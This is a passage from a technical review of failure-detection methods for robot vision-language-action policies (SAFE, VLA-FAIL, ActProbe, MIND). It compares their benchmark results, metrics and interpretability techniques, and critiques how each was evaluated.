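SAFE-MLP's four-point lead over the best nearest-neighbour distance is not reliable, because it comes mostly from SimplerEnv. Without that benchmark, SAFE-MLP averages 0.76 and the nearest-neighbour distance averages 0.75. On held-out tasks with π0-FAST and π0 in LIBERO, other detectors did slightly better than either version of SAFE. SAFE-MLP's held-out results also varied between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the benchmark, because each repetition held out different tasks and some tasks are harder than others.

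The table compares a trained probe with simpler ways of using the same labels, so it also doesn't measure the value of failure examples. Gu and colleagues gave failed rollouts to the distance-based detectors and logpZO as well as to the probe. These detectors score a hidden state by its distance from past successes minus its distance from past failures, so none of them is a pure novelty detector.

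The tasks held out from the probe were not necessarily new to the policy. The LIBERO policies had already trained on them. The Franka policy had trained on a large collection of demonstrations recorded in other laboratories, so its test is closer to a novel situation. On the Franka tasks, SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64, so it would rank a random failure below a random success in more than a third of cases. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks are more varied and that their failures have no common meaning. If so, the shared failure region is specific to certain policies and benchmarks.

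### Why Mahalanobis distance fell so far

Mahalanobis distance nearly matched SAFE on seen tasks, but its score fell from 0.80 on those tasks to 0.67 on held-out ones. About 70% of that drop comes from SimplerEnv, where the score fell from 0.88 to 0.53. The held-out scores on SimplerEnv had a standard deviation of 0.32, so the detector must have done much worse than chance in some repetitions.

One likely reason is that a detector can do well on seen tasks by recognising the task. The policy's success rates on the four tasks of one SimplerEnv robot were 77%, 50%, 80% and 40%. A detector that scored each rollout only by its task's success rate would have an AUROC of 0.69 across the four tasks. Distances to past successes and failures contain this information, because most stored failures come from the hard tasks. The advantage disappears when there is only one held-out task.

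This can't explain the results on the Franka arm, where every task had as many failures as successes and the score for Mahalanobis distance still fell from 0.76 to 0.54. The distance's scaling probably matters too, because it magnifies directions in which the seen tasks happened to vary little.

For example, suppose one feature averages 0 in successes and 3 in failures, with a variance of 1 in both. A typical failure has a squared distance of 9 from past successes and 0 from past failures, so its score, the first distance minus the second, is 9. A typical success scores −9. A second feature, unrelated to failure, averages 0 in both groups but has a variance of 0.04 in past successes and 0.01 in past failures. If a new task shifts this feature by 0.5 in a failing rollout, the distance from successes grows by 6.25 and the distance from failures by 25. The score falls to −9.75, below that of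 a typical success. A trained probe can learn to ignore the second feature if the training tasks show that it is irrelevant.

### False alarms on new tasks

Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on successful rollouts of seen tasks and applied them to held-out tasks, so the conformal guarantee no longer applied. The paper's appendix plots the false alarm rate per successful rollout against the target α without listing the values. The rate stayed close to the target for OpenVLA in LIBERO and for SimplerEnv, but exceeded it on the other three benchmarks, including the one with the Franka arm. No other detector met its target on every benchmark either. *SAFECAST* (2026) later examined how such thresholds fail when conditions change.

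Even on seen tasks, the guarantee covers only the average over all tasks. With ten equally common tasks and a 15% target, the detector could flag every successful rollout of one task and still meet the target, as long as it flagged no more than about 5.6% of successful rollouts on average in the other nine.

### Alarm times and human judgement

To judge the timing of the alarms, Gu and colleagues watched videos of the failed rollouts and marked when each failure happened, or when a person should have taken over. With α set to 15%, SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before the marked time for both π0 and π0-FAST. It flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures in LIBERO after the first step.

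The robot has hardly moved at the first step, so an alarm there must be a response to the scene, the instruction or the policy's first plan, rather than to a mistake. Such an early alarm could help decide whether to start at all. But rollouts that start from the same position and succeed might also trigger it, and this is one of the benchmarks where false alarms exceeded the target. The 40% is therefore hard to interpret without the share of successful rollouts flagged at the first step.

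The marking rules also make alarms more likely to count as early. If the robot froze, the annotators marked the failure a few seconds later, and if it kept missing its grasp, they marked it after several attempts, since the robot might still have recovered. If it ran out of time, they marked the end of the rollout, so any alarm in that rollout counted as early. Many failures in two of the timing plots were timeouts, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge are hard to detect.

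In the Franka arm examples, the alarms came later, one after the arm had frozen and another after the object had slipped from the gripper. The project page for *SAFE* shows similar alarms after a robot got stuck holding the handle of a lid or repeatedly failed to grasp a carrot. A late alarm for a frozen arm mainly wastes time, but if the slipping object is a full glass, the alarm comes too late to prevent the spill.

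### The cost of collecting failures

Training SAFE requires failed rollouts, which become harder to collect as policies improve. π0 fails about 15% of the time in LIBERO, so collecting 30 failures for one task would take roughly 200 rollouts. The Franka experiment used 390 failures. In simulation, collecting failures takes only computing time, but on a real robot someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, and some failures break things. The most dangerous failures are likely to be the rarest in the training data, because people try to prevent them.

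Xu and colleagues also warn that a classifier trained on known failures may miss new kinds. SAFE's held-out tests address this only partly, since a policy can still fail at a new task in a familiar way, such as missing a grasp or freezing. A stricter test would hold out a type of failure, such as by training the probe on data without dropped objects and then measuring how many drops it detects. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids the need to collect failures by comparing the policy's features with its training data.

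## VLA-FAIL and ActProbe, which compare internal features with emitted actions

A monitor can read a policy's actions without access to the network. Reading hidden states is therefore worth the extra work only if they reveal failures that the actions don't show, or reveal them earlier. Two papers from June 2026 seem to disagree on whether they do. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal features tend to give earlier warnings, while actions tend to give more accurate ones. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the actions, and early in a rollout it predicts failure better than SAFE, the probe on hidden states, especially on new tasks.

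### Distance from the fine-tuning data

VLA-FAIL computes two scores to monitor VLAs fine-tuned on demonstrations of their tasks. One measures how far the policy's last-layer features are from its features on the fine-tuning data. The other measures how much successive plans disagree.

Seligmann and colleagues tested it on π0.5 and on X-VLA, a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters. At each query, π0.5 plans a chunk of 20 actions and X-VLA a chunk of 30. The last hidden layer contains one vector of 1,024 numbers for each action in the chunk, and a final linear layer turns each vector into an action.

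Both policies generate actions by flow matching, which starts from a chunk of random numbers and adjusts it in several steps until it becomes a usable plan. The last-layer features therefore depend on the random start as well as the observation, so the same scene gives different features each time. To remove this variation, VLA-FAIL draws one random chunk in advance and reuses it at every query. It runs the network once on the current observation and this fixed chunk, at the first adjustment step, and reads the features from that pass. It uses the first step because the network is trained on pure noise there, whatever the scene. At later steps the network is trained on half-finished plans that suit the scene, so a fixed chunk would itself be an unusual input.

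This choice of features can make a large difference. Seligmann and colleagues applied the imitation-error score of Römer and colleagues to π0.5's last-layer features on real tasks. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of flagged rollouts that really fail) over all levels of recall (the detection rate). A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the policy's failure rate. The area was 0.49 with random noise and features from all adjustment steps, and 0.73 with the fixed chunk and features from only the first step.

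VLA-FAIL's own score is a Mahalanobis distance, as in MDX, but with a separate mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ for each position *i* in the chunk:

s = maxᵢ (fᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (fᵢ − μᵢ).

The positions need separate statistics because pooling them can hide an unusual value. Suppose a feature averages 0 at the first position and 4 at the last, with a variance of 1 at each. Pooling the two gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 5. For a value of 4 at the first position, the squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance, is only 0.8 with the pooled statistics but 16 with that position's own. For X-VLA in a toy kitchen, separate statistics raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 1.00.

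MDX takes the smallest distance over the possible actions, whereas VLA-FAIL takes the largest over the positions, so one unusual vector is enough to raise an alarm. A chi-squared threshold meant for a single position would therefore cause too many false alarms. VLA-FAIL avoids this by setting its threshold from the scores of successful rollouts, which are also maxima over the positions. The type of distance seems to matter less than the features, since Römer and colleagues' score and logpZO, the best score in FAIL-Detect, did about as well on average with the same features. However, both require training another network.

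### Disagreement between successive plans

The policy executes only the first part of each chunk before it plans again, so the rest of the old plan overlaps in time with the new one. VLA-FAIL compares where the two plans put the gripper. Along each spatial axis, it averages the absolute differences over the overlap and divides by the distance the new plan spans.

Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 centimetres, and the new plan puts it at 10, 9 and 8. The average difference is 2 centimetres and the new plan spans 2 centimetres, so the score in this direction is 1. In a fast motion that spans 20 centimetres, the same average difference would score 0.1. Dividing by the span reflects the idea that a small change of plan matters more when the robot is moving slowly and precisely.

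Policies also change their plans during successful rollouts, so VLA-FAIL smooths this score heavily. At each query, the smoothed score is 90% of its previous value plus 10% of the new reading. If the disagreement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven queries to pass 0.5. The feature score works without smoothing, so it doesn't have this delay.

The idea of comparing overlapping plans comes from STAC, the action-based detector in the box-closing experiments described earlier. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced STAC. It samples a batch of plans at each query and compares batches from consecutive queries as distributions, so a policy that could pass an obstacle on either side doesn't count as inconsistent just because two individual plans differ. Seligmann and colleagues used 32 samples per query and had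 to run STAC on recordings, because it was too slow to keep up with the robot.

STAC detected only 44% of failures in tests where most failures came from the policy steadily following a bad plan. Agia and colleagues therefore ran it alongside a vision-language model that watched the video and judged whether the task was progressing. Together they detected 93%, with 7 percentage points more false alarms. One of the vision-language models they used took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because a robot that stalls or drifts off course doesn't need immediate help. That seems right for a stalled arm, but a robot steadily carrying a hot pan to the wrong place needs help immediately.

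### Requiring one signal or both

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. FIPER, Römer and colleagues' detector, requires both its embedding score and its action score to pass their thresholds. If each score alone causes false alarms in at most 5% of successful rollouts, requiring both keeps the rate at or below 5%, while alarming on either one can raise it to as much as 10%.

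Römer and colleagues compared the two rules on three simulated and two real tasks. With constant thresholds, requiring both signals detected 59% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successful rollouts. Accepting either signal detected 93% of failures but raised false alarms in 57% of successful rollouts. Both false-alarm rates exceed the targets of 1% to 10%, probably because the tests included successful rollouts in changed conditions. The version they recommend requires both signals and uses time-varying thresholds, which have no formal guarantee. It detected 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful rollouts.

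They also tested each signal separately. On average, the embedding score raised its first alarm 18% of the way through detected failures, and the action score 25%. Their balanced accuracies were 67% and 74%, respectively. The internal signal was therefore earlier but less accurate, as in *VLA-FAIL*, and its early alarms were not always useful. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, the embedding score fired after 2% of the rollout, with a balanced accuracy of 55%, close to chance.

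### Penalised detection time

Average detection time normally covers only the failures that a detector caught, so missing the failures it would have caught late improves its average. Seligmann and colleagues therefore propose a penalised detection time, which counts a missed failure as if the alarm had come at the end of the rollout.

Suppose three rollouts fail. A detector fires 20% of the way through the first and halfway through the second, but never in the third. Its penalised detection time counts the miss as 1, giving (0.2 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or about 0.57. If the detector also missed the second failure, the average over detected failures would improve from 0.35 to 0.2, but the penalised time would rise to 0.73.

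A lower threshold raises alarms earlier but also raises more false ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, Seligmann and colleagues plot the penalised time against precision and take the area under the curve, where smaller is better. The curve starts at the precision of a detector that flags everything, which equals the failure rate, and ends at a precision of 1. Suppose half the rollouts fail, one threshold gives a precision of 0.75 with a penalised time of 0.4, and a higher one gives a precision of 1 with a time of 0.7. The area is then 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.275.

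This area depends on how often the policy succeeds. A detector that never fires has a penalised time of 1 everywhere, so its area equals the width of the range, which is the policy's success rate. The same area can therefore be good for a policy that usually succeeds and poor for one that usually fails. Dividing the area by the success rate corrects for this and gives an average penalised time between 0 and 1.

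### Results in simulation

Seligmann and colleagues ran about 2,400 rollouts per policy on each of four sets of LIBERO-Plus tasks, which are modified versions of the standard LIBERO tasks. The table shows averages across the four sets. For the last two columns, they used 100 successful rollouts to set a threshold for each score, with a target of false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts.

| Policy and signal | Precision-recall area | Detection-time area | Failures detected | False alarms per successful rollout |
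|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, features | 0.87 | 0.20 | 58% | 5% |
| X-VLA, actions | 0.96 | 0.27 | 82% | 5% |
| X-VLA, either | 0.94 | 0.18 | 90% | 9% |
| π0.5, features | 0.64 | 0.52 | 72% | 6% |
| π0.5, actions | 0.75 | 0.46 | 80% | 6% |
| π0.5, either | 0.72 | 0.47 | 87% | 10% |

(The paper's table of detection rates seems to have swapped the columns for the feature score and STAC. As printed, the combination detects fewer failures than one of its two parts, which is impossible. The rates above assume the swap.)

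For X-VLA, the feature score warns earlier but is less accurate. Dividing by the success rates gives an average penalised time of about 0.31 for features and 0.43 for actions. For π0.5, the action score warns earlier and is more accurate, with an average of about 0.55 for actions and 0.62 for features. The paper's general conclusion that features warn earlier therefore holds for only one of the two policies in simulation.

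The smoothing may explain part of this. The settings list a chunk length of 5 for π0.5 and 20 for X-VLA. If each policy takes that many actions between queries, seven queries span 35 actions with π0.5 but 140 with X-VLA, so X-VLA's action score would respond much more slowly. The policies also differ in design, as X-VLA's action network receives only the final output of its vision-language model, while π0.5's receives information from every layer.

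Raising an alarm whenever either score signaled a failure nearly doubled the false alarms, as expected, but detected more failures than either score alone. The gain was largest for X-VLA on the long tasks, where features alone caught 36% of failures, actions alone 43%, and the combination 74%, so the two scores must have caught mostly different failures there.

### Six tasks on a real robot

Each policy also learned six tasks on a real robot arm, from 100 demonstrations per task. Some test rollouts began with objects in new places, in different colours or of different kinds, but the task was always possible. The table gives the percentage of failures detected using the features, the actions and the combination, in that order. The false alarm rates are for the combination, per successful rollout.

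| Task | X-VLA: detected | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: detected | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two small blocks | 7 / 47 / 52 | 0% | 3 / 82 / 82 | 14% |
| Put red cubes in a drawer | 96 / 40 / 96 | 7% | 61 / 50 / 69 | 33% |
| Put one cup inside another | 44 / 94 / 96 | 8% | not usable | not usable |
| Move a carrot in a toy kitchen | 100 / 100 / 100 | 14% | 1 / 89 / 89 | 12% |
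| Stack two T-shaped objects | 87 / 89 / 89 | 0% | 53 / 35 / 66 | 0% |
| Put the named cup in a toy mixer | 89 / 90 / 92 | 17% | 24 / 17 / 33 | 0% |

The published π0.5 figures for the cups repeat those for X-VLA exactly, which must be an error.

The feature score's very low detection rates come partly from the threshold. With 20 calibration rollouts and a 5% target, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one successful rollout with an unusually high score can make it too high for most failures to exceed. For π0.5 on the block task, the feature score had a precision-recall area of 0.73, well above the failure rate of 44%, yet it detected only 3% of failures at this threshold. Another problem in the toy kitchen was that the precision-recall area for π0.5 varied widely with the random chunk that VLA-FAIL fixed.

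The false alarm rates are also rough, because few successful rollouts remained after calibration. X-VLA stacked the T-shaped objects in about 22 of 104 rollouts, and calibration used 20 of those, so the 0% false alarm rate comes from about two rollouts.

On measures that don't depend on a fixed threshold, the averages over the six tasks resemble the simulation results. For X-VLA, the features had a slightly smaller detection-time area than the actions (0.20 against 0.22) and a lower precision-recall area (0.91 against 0.95). For π0.5, the actions did better on both measures.

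The action score did well when the robot made fast, jerky movements, as in the block and kitchen tasks. The feature score tended to do better when the policy kept repeating the same attempt or fell back on a default motion that didn't suit the scene. Both scores can miss a robot that stops or ignores its instruction without moving erratically, because its features look familiar and its plans are consistent with each other. They may also miss the arm that kept reaching for the missing salad dressing, although the bottle's absence could still change the features.

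VLA-FAIL makes each query 1% to 2% longer, going from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 for π0.5. Before deployment, the fine-tuning data has to pass through the network once, which took about an hour for one task. Anyone who downloads a policy without that data can't compute the feature score.

### ActProbe's two numbers per plan

Huang and colleagues compute two numbers from each new plan. The first is its disagreement with the previous plan, measured as the mean squared difference over the timesteps both plans cover. The second is its magnitude, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which they use because oversized corrections often precede a failure. For OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so has no overlapping plans, they measure disagreement as the squared difference between consecutive actions.

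A recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters turns these numbers into a failure probability at each query. It trains on successful and failed rollouts with one label per rollout, as SAFE does. The alarm goes off when the highest probability so far passes a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold, with a target of false alarms in 15% of successful rollouts.

To test early prediction, Huang and colleagues computed the AUROC from each detector's highest score in the first quarter of every rollout. The table compares ActProbe with SAFE-MLP on tasks used to train the detectors ("seen") and on held-out tasks ("new"). RoboCasa simulates household chores, and GR00T is a VLA from NVIDIA.

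| Policy and simulator | ActProbe, seen | SAFE-MLP, seen | ActProbe, new | SAFE-MLP, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.714 | 0.589 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.679 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.615 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, short tasks | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.738 | 0.710 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, long tasks | 0.827 | 0.747 | not tested | not tested |

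On seen tasks, ActProbe and SAFE-MLP perform almost equally, averaging 0.77 and 0.76, though SAFE-MLP scores higher with OpenVLA and on the short RoboCasa tasks with π0.5. On new tasks, ActProbe scores higher in all four settings, by 9 points on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that hidden states mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a small probe learns what the training tasks look like. SAFE's drop in performance on held-out Franka tasks fits this explanation.

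Further support comes from a version of STAC that uses only the plans the policy already generates. Although it has no trained network, it beat SAFE-MLP on new tasks with π0 (0.652) and GR00T (0.738), but not with π0.5 (0.660).

The real-robot results are much less encouraging. Huang and colleagues recorded 24 rollouts of two picking tasks on a humanoid robot and applied detectors trained in simulation. They counted a detector as correct if it fired on a failure or did not fire on a success. ActProbe was correct in 11 rollouts, SAFE-MLP in 5 and STAC in 1. Either always firing or never firing would have been correct in at least 12, depending on whether failures or successes were more common. ActProbe therefore wasn't useful on this robot, although it did better than the other two detectors.

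### Elapsed time and the task description

ActProbe also receives two inputs that don't come from the policy's actions. A language model turns the task description into a vector that sets the recurrent network's initial memory, and each query includes the elapsed time as a fraction of the time limit.

Huang and colleagues tested how the task description affects ActProbe, using GR00T on five categories of RoboCasa tasks. ActProbe's AUROC averaged 0.77 with the correct description, 0.67 without one, and 0.57 with a description from a different category. SAFE-MLP averaged 0.66, so most of ActProbe's lead in this test came from the description. The network could use the description to infer how large the commands for a task normally are, as Huang and colleagues intend. It could also use the description to predict which tasks are hard, which would raise the AUROC even if the network detected nothing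 during the rollout.

Elapsed time can also reveal the outcome, because successful LIBERO rollouts end early. Suppose the limit is 100 queries and a successful rollout takes 60. If the first quarter refers to each rollout's own length, as the paper's wording suggests, it covers 15 queries of the successful rollout and 25 of a failed one. A score that only rose with time would then rank the failed rollout higher. Over whole rollouts, ActProbe's AUROC on new tasks was 0.99 with both OpenVLA and GR00T, but ranking rollouts by length alone might do about as well.

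SAFE-MLP's score also accumulates over time, so the comparison doesn't necessarily favour ActProbe. But some of the early prediction that Huang and colleagues report may come from the greater length of failed rollouts, and they don't report a version without elapsed time. Römer and colleagues found that scores summed over a whole rollout distinguish failures mainly by this greater length. Seligmann and colleagues avoided the problem on their real robot by letting every rollout continue to the time limit, even after a success.

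### Which signal comes first

The two papers compare different internal signals with emitted actions. VLA-FAIL measures the distance to the policy's fine-tuning data, which covers the tasks in the test. SAFE-MLP learns from labelled rollouts of some tasks and is then tested on others. ActProbe has a clear advantage only on these new tasks, so its advantage mainly shows that probes like SAFE-MLP generalise poorly to them. Huang and colleagues also tested one distance between hidden states, but they measured it from the detector's training rollouts, and its AUROC on new tasks averaged only 0.53. VLA-FAIL's distance has not been tested on held-out tasks in this way.

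The action signals also differ. VLA-FAIL uses a fixed formula with heavy smoothing, so its signal is slow by design. ActProbe uses a network that can react to a single unusual plan and takes the time and the task as inputs. The evaluation measures differ as well. AUROC over the first quarter measures only how well the scores rank rollouts early on, while the detection-time area counts every alarm up to the end of the rollout.

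A cleaner comparison tests the same classifier on actions alone and on actions plus hidden states. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) did this in *VLA-Scope*, using OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks and holding out one task at a time. They varied the camera view, lighting, instruction and other conditions across 1,400 rollouts, of which 649 failed. Their logistic regression used 14 statistics of the actions so far and the type of alteration, which a second classifier inferred from the first image and the instruction. After 60 of at most 220 actions, its AUROC was 0.79. Adding a running average of last-layer hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.85. The classifier with hidden states also did better than ActProbe and SAFE-MLP, which Zhu and colleagues retrained on the same rollouts.

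Because this test scores every rollout after the same number of actions, a rollout's length can't reveal its outcome. The result suggests that OpenVLA's hidden states contain early information about failure that simple statistics of its actions lack. But the held-out tasks were similar to the others, and the training data included the same seven types of alteration. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) cites a related finding by Mahato and Ren that a linear probe could detect signs of near-term failure in OpenVLA's activations when the images changed.

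SAFE's whole-rollout labels may partly explain its weakness. These labels cover the steps after the mistake, and Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that this teaches a probe to recognise rollouts that have already failed. They trained their own probe only on the steps before the mistake. On new tasks, it improved on the strongest trained alternative by up to 30% on their measure of early detection. ActProbe uses the same kind of labels, so it might also benefit from this change.

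Neither *VLA-FAIL* nor *ActProbe* measures lead time. Both express alarm times as fractions of a rollout, and Podolinsky and colleagues criticise ActProbe's evaluation for this reason. Seligmann and colleagues answer the general objection by saying that marking the moment of failure takes a lot of work and is arbitrary when a robot may try again. Their answer is fair for a missed grasp but not for a dropped cup, where an alarm 30% of the way through the rollout could come before or after the drop.

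## MIND, a monitor built on named internal features

The detectors so far reduce the policy's activations or actions to a single score, so an operator who gets an alarm knows that a run is going wrong but not how. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIND, a monitor whose inputs have names, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". With each alarm, MIND lists the named inputs that raised the score most, and a language model turns the list into a short note. MIND does not attempt recovery. The paper measures alarm times from a defined moment of failure, which *VLA-FAIL* and *ActProbe* do not.

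### Splitting activations into sparse features

A single coordinate of a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. A policy keeps track of more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network, trained on recorded activations, that rewrites each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

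x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ.

Each direction *u*ᵢ has length 1. In this section, a feature is one such direction, and αᵢ measures how strongly it is on. The network computes each αᵢ as a weighted sum of the coordinates of *x* and replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ,

where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second keeps most features off.

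Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, *b* is zero, and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) is then either 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or 2 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so training favours the single-feature version. If the policy often uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) for one quantity, that quantity gets its own feature.

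For OpenVLA, MIND reads layer 20, where each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers. The list has 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 are active for a typical vector. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, reconstructing the vectors from these features misses about a fifth of the variance.

MIND's features may leave out information that the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions while the simulated robot was running. At layers 16 and 24, the success rate fell from 68% to almost zero, although the reconstructions explained more than 99% of the variance. MIND only reads the activations, so it can't disrupt the policy in this way.

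### How a feature gets a name

Ahmed and colleagues settled on a list of concepts before looking at any features. State concepts describe the present, such as the gripper being near the bowl. Decision concepts describe the coming action, such as closing the gripper. In simulated tasks, the simulator records when each concept is true.

A feature is named after a concept if it has a precision of at least 90%, a recall of at least 5% and at least 50 firings. Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. For example, if a feature fires 100 times, 95 of them while the gripper is about to close, and the gripper is about to close 950 times in total, the precision is 95% and the recall 10%. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. Weak activations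 tend to be less specific, so the test is also run with only activations above 10%, 20% or 30% of the feature's maximum counted as firings.

A feature then keeps its name only if it passes the same test on held-out episodes, where it must fire in at least five episodes, with no more than half of its firings in any one episode. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues chose names using nine tasks from twelve starting positions, then tested them at eight other starting positions and on a tenth task. At the new starting positions, 15 to 31 features per set of tasks kept a decision name and 13 to 28 kept a state name. The same rule gave no names to individual neurons or to features in an untrained copy of the policy.

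Because the recall requirement is only 5%, a feature can meet it while being inactive in 95% of the moments when its concept is true. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the policy does not represent the concept.

### General or memorised features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, had found that most such features are memorised, or tied to a particular episode or scene. They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets, then trained a classifier on four measures: the share of episodes in which a feature activates, how often it activates within an episode, how strongly, and for how long. For models trained on LIBERO, the classifier labelled more than 99% of OpenVLA's features as memorised, and 97% of those in the vision-language part of π0.5. The figure was 89% for a π0.5 trained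 on DROID, a more varied collection of real-robot demonstrations.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged all the tokens of a time step into one vector before fitting the autoencoder. MIND encodes each token separately. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. When they replaced activations in π0.5 with reconstructions, the policy succeeded in 90% of rollouts if the autoencoder handled each action token separately, but in 3% if it used their average. However, another VLA, SmolVLA, did about equally well either way. Swann and colleagues also tried keeping the text tokens separate, and still found fewer than ten general features per layer.

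The two results for OpenVLA are also similar as a share of all features. MIND's names passed the held-out test for at most 59 of 16,384 features (0.4%), and Swann and colleagues classed 42 of 9,389 as general (also 0.4%). MIND's count for a single layer is higher because its list of features is longer. The gap is larger for π0.5, since MIND's monitor uses about 12% of all features, but a feature can enter the monitor without its name having passed the held-out test.

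Both methods probably undercount general features. MIND can only name concepts on its list, and Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier penalises features that respond to rare events. One feature the classifier labelled as memorised fired in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mentioned a lid, across different lids and scenes. However, MIND's names only have to hold within one set of similar tasks, which is a weak test of generality. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses the four measures and also separates general features that describe the current situation from those that predict what comes next, much as MIND separates state concepts from decision concepts.

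### Testing a feature by clamping it

A feature can accompany an action without contributing to it. To test whether a feature affects the policy's actions, Ahmed and colleagues clamp it, which means holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value at every step while the policy controls the robot. If clamping the feature named "move up" sends the arm up, the feature can cause that movement.

In OpenVLA, this worked for twelve of fourteen motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, and the arm moved 5 to 22 centimetres along the named axis within 20 steps. Clamping other features, or a random direction of the same size, raised the share by at most 8 percentage points.

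In π0.5, clamping moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping the feature for moving along +x reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the names are still correct, because probes trained on labelled examples show the same reversal. The features that do push the arm along +x are mostly associated with movement along −x, but too weakly to be named for it. A feature that reliably predicts a movement is still useful to a monitor, but the reversal weakens the claim that the policy uses that feature to produce the movement.

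Clamping also shows only what happens at an extreme value. Switching a feature off tests more directly whether the policy normally needs it. When Jin and colleagues switched off single features that change at key moments of OpenVLA's movements, success fell from 68% to 49% on average, while switching off random features made no difference. In the part of π0.5 that generates actions, switching off almost any of their top-ranked features reduced success to nearly zero, so a large effect there is weak evidence of what a feature means.

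### From named features to an alarm

MIND keeps five numbers for each named feature. The first is whether the feature is on at any token of the current step. The next three are running averages of this on-off value over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames. The fifth is the switching rate, the average number of changes between on and off per frame over the last 16 frames. A feature that switches every frame and one that stays on for eight frames and then off for eight both average 0.5, but their switching rates are 1 and about 0.06.

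All these numbers together form a vector *z*ₜ, and the score is a weighted sum,

sₜ = w·zₜ + w₀.

Logistic regression sets the weights using frames from successful episodes and frames from after the failure began in failed episodes. The fitting data leave out the earlier frames of failed episodes, which SAFE labels as failures. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. Ahmed and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful episodes used for fitting would raise a false alarm.

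Because the score is a weighted sum, its difference from the score *s̄* of an average successful frame splits exactly into one term per number:

sₜ − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ (zₜⱼ − z̄ⱼ).

MIND adds up the terms for each concept and ranks the concepts by their totals.

The exact split applies only to this linear score. MIND's best-known figures, the π0.5 results in simulation, come from a tree-based model. Its best results for OpenVLA use the highest of three scores, only one of which is the plain linear score. The most accurate alarms therefore can't always be explained exactly.

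### A gripper that closes too early

In one recorded failure, the robot has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate, but the gripper closes short of the bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or closed the gripper too soon. MIND distinguishes the two by comparing two features. If "gripper near bowl" is on while the gripper is too far away, the policy represents the gripper as closer to the bowl than it is. If "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, the policy is closing the gripper without representing the bowl as within reach.

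This failure showed the second pattern. "Bowl grasped" never activated either, and the feature for moving down flickered as the arm hovered. The following table uses invented numbers to show how such a pattern could raise the score.

| Input | Weight | Average in successes | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next, 16-frame average | 4 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +2.0 |
| Bowl grasped, 64-frame average | −3 | 0.40 | 0 | +1.2 |
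| Moving down next, switching rate | 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.4 |
| Gripper near bowl, 16-frame average | −1 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Arm approaching bowl, 16-frame average | −1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.3 |

The contributions add up to 3.6. If an average successful frame scores −3, the current score is 0.6. The closing decision and the missing grasp contribute most, as they did in the recorded failure, so MIND reports that the gripper closed too early.

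This explanation is plausible but not well tested. It relies on the "gripper near bowl" feature being inactive, but a named feature can be inactive in most cases where its concept is present. The published clamping tests on OpenVLA cover arm movements and turns, not the gripper or any state concept, so they did not test either of the two features MIND compares.

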